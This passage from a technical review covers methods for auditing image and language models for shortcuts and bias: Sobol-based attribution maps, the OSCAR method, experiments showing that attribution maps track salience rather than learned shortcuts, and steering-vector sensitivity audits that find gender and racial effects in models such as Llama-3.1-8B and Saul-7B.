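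The unexplained share, about 22% for the brain-age network's estimates, can also come from an unrecorded factor or from a nonlinear effect of a single factor. Because ICON relies on observed data, Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

### Attribution maps and global factors

An attribution map assigns an importance to every pixel or region of an image. The simplest method covers one region at a time and records how far the score falls. This is a baseline sweep with regions as the factors, and like other baseline sweeps it can miss interactions. In a photograph of a face, covering one eye or the mouth alone may hardly lower the score, while covering both together lowers it a lot.

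Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, presented an early method for computing variance-based indices for image regions. They divided the image into a grid, dimmed all the cells by random amounts, and used Jansen's formulas to estimate a first-order and a total index for each cell. With an 11-by-11 grid and 32 rows, explaining one image takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 model runs.

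These indices measure interactions between image regions, not between properties such as rotation and brightness. Brightness affects every pixel, so no region of the map corresponds to it. If a classifier labels every bright image A, the map may be faint and even, because covering any one cell changes the average brightness only slightly. If the map highlights a bright patch of sky, the auditor cannot tell whether the classifier responds to the sky or to the brightness. Noise from a particular scanner raises the same difficulty because it also covers the whole image.

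### OSCAR

OSCAR, a method by Achara and colleagues, compares attribution maps from three networks. The first is the network under audit. The second performs the same task but was trained on data balanced for the suspected attribute, such as sex. The third predicts the attribute itself. For each network, OSCAR divides every map into regions, ranks the regions by importance within each image, and takes each region's median rank over the test images.

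It then removes from the audited network's and the attribute predictor's rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can predict, and correlates what is left. A high partial correlation means that the audited network differs from the balanced one by favouring the same regions as the attribute predictor. Each region's contribution to the correlation shows where the audited network and the attribute predictor agree.

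With the strongly biased training sets, one type of network had partial correlations of 0.96 for the photographs of celebrities, 0.91 for the chest X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. The correlations fell as Achara and colleagues made the training data more balanced, which suggests that OSCAR responds to the shortcut and not just to the presence of the attribute. The correlations for the celebrity photographs became negative, which Achara and colleagues take as a sign that the cues for gender lie in particular parts of the face. Those for the X-rays approached zero, which they take as a sign that the cues for sex are spread over the image.

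OSCAR needs training data with the attribute recorded, two extra networks, and images in which the same region shows roughly the same thing. Its significance test shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but neighbouring regions usually have similar importance, so the test can make a correlation look more certain than it is. The median ranks can also hide a shortcut that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps a separate map for each image and groups similar maps.

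### Salience or informativeness

Auditors who use attribution maps often assume that a highlighted feature helped the network predict the label. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this assumption with photographs of cats and dogs. They added a translucent watermark to 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in one training set, to half of each in a second, and to none in a third. Networks trained on the first set learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, with an AUC of 0.92 on similar test images and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

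Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. They divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 2 with the watermark and about 1 without it, regardless of the training set. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained only 2% to 3% in a comparison of the first two training sets.

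The ratio was highest for networks trained on images without watermarks. A simple edge detector, which does not use the network, also highlighted the watermark. The maps therefore mostly reflected how much the watermark stood out in the image.

In a further test, Clark and colleagues reversed the pixel coding, so that high numbers stood for dark instead of bright. The networks classified the images about as well as before. But two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and a third did so for two of the three training sets. One likely reason is that these methods multiply a pixel's influence by its value, so pixels with values near zero get little importance.

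In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues tested a global factor, lightness. They trained networks to tell animals from vehicles after darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. The AUC fell from 0.968 to 0.643 when lightness no longer predicted the class. They then measured how much importance each method assigned to lightness, as opposed to hue and saturation. For four of the five methods, this share depended on the lightness of the test image and hardly on the training data. The fifth, deconvolution, assigned more importance to lightness in darkened and brightened images only if the network had learned the shortcut. Testing accuracy on images with balanced lightness revealed the shortcut far more clearly than most of the maps did.

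These results are strong evidence against diagnosing a shortcut from a single attribution map. They are weaker evidence against OSCAR, which removes much of what the audited network's map has in common with a balanced network's map. Clark and colleagues did find a consistent difference between networks with and without the watermark shortcut, but it was so small that an auditor would need many images to detect it. They also did not test Grad-CAM, the attribution method used in OSCAR's main experiments.

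### Steering internal states

Steering changes a factor inside the network instead of in the input. It can help when a factor is hard to isolate in the input, such as gender in a text, where names, occupations and hobbies all carry hints. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, use it to audit language models. They first find a direction *v* in one layer that separates, for example, masculine from feminine texts. For each test input, they remove the part of the activations that lies along this direction, which leaves a neutral state h₀, and then set the activations to

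h₀ + λv,

where λ runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2. The rest of the model computes the output as usual. The slope of a straight line through the outputs is the measure of sensitivity.

In a simulated credit decision, changing the applicant's stated gender moved the output of the model Llama-3.1-8B by less than one percentage point, while steering gave a slope of about 5 points. The largest gap was in a simulated trial, in which a legal model, Saul-7B, decided whether to convict a defendant. Positive numbers mean more convictions for Black defendants:

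| How the audit changed race | Effect on convictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Defendant's dialect | 2.9 |
| Race stated in the prompt | −14.7 |
| Steering, with a direction from dialects | 19.7 |
| Steering, with a direction from writers' racial identities | 4.6 |

The first and third rows suggest that steering uncovers a bias that editing the input misses. But the second row shows that a different edit had a large effect in the opposite direction, and the last shows that the size of the steering effect depends on where the steering direction comes from. The two steering directions also came from different layers. The figures are on different scales because the edits compare two groups of inputs, while a slope gives the change per unit of λ.

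Steering works only as well as the direction represents the factor. For scanner type, an auditor could use the difference between the average activations for two machines as the direction, but if the machines served different patients, it would also include differences between the patients. Steering can also push activations into states that no real image produces. The slope can be zero even when the output changes, for example if it rises at both ends of the range, so the auditor should plot the whole curve. To check whether scanner type interacts with brightness, the auditor can steer along the scanner direction with normal images and then with dimmed ones, and compare the two curves.
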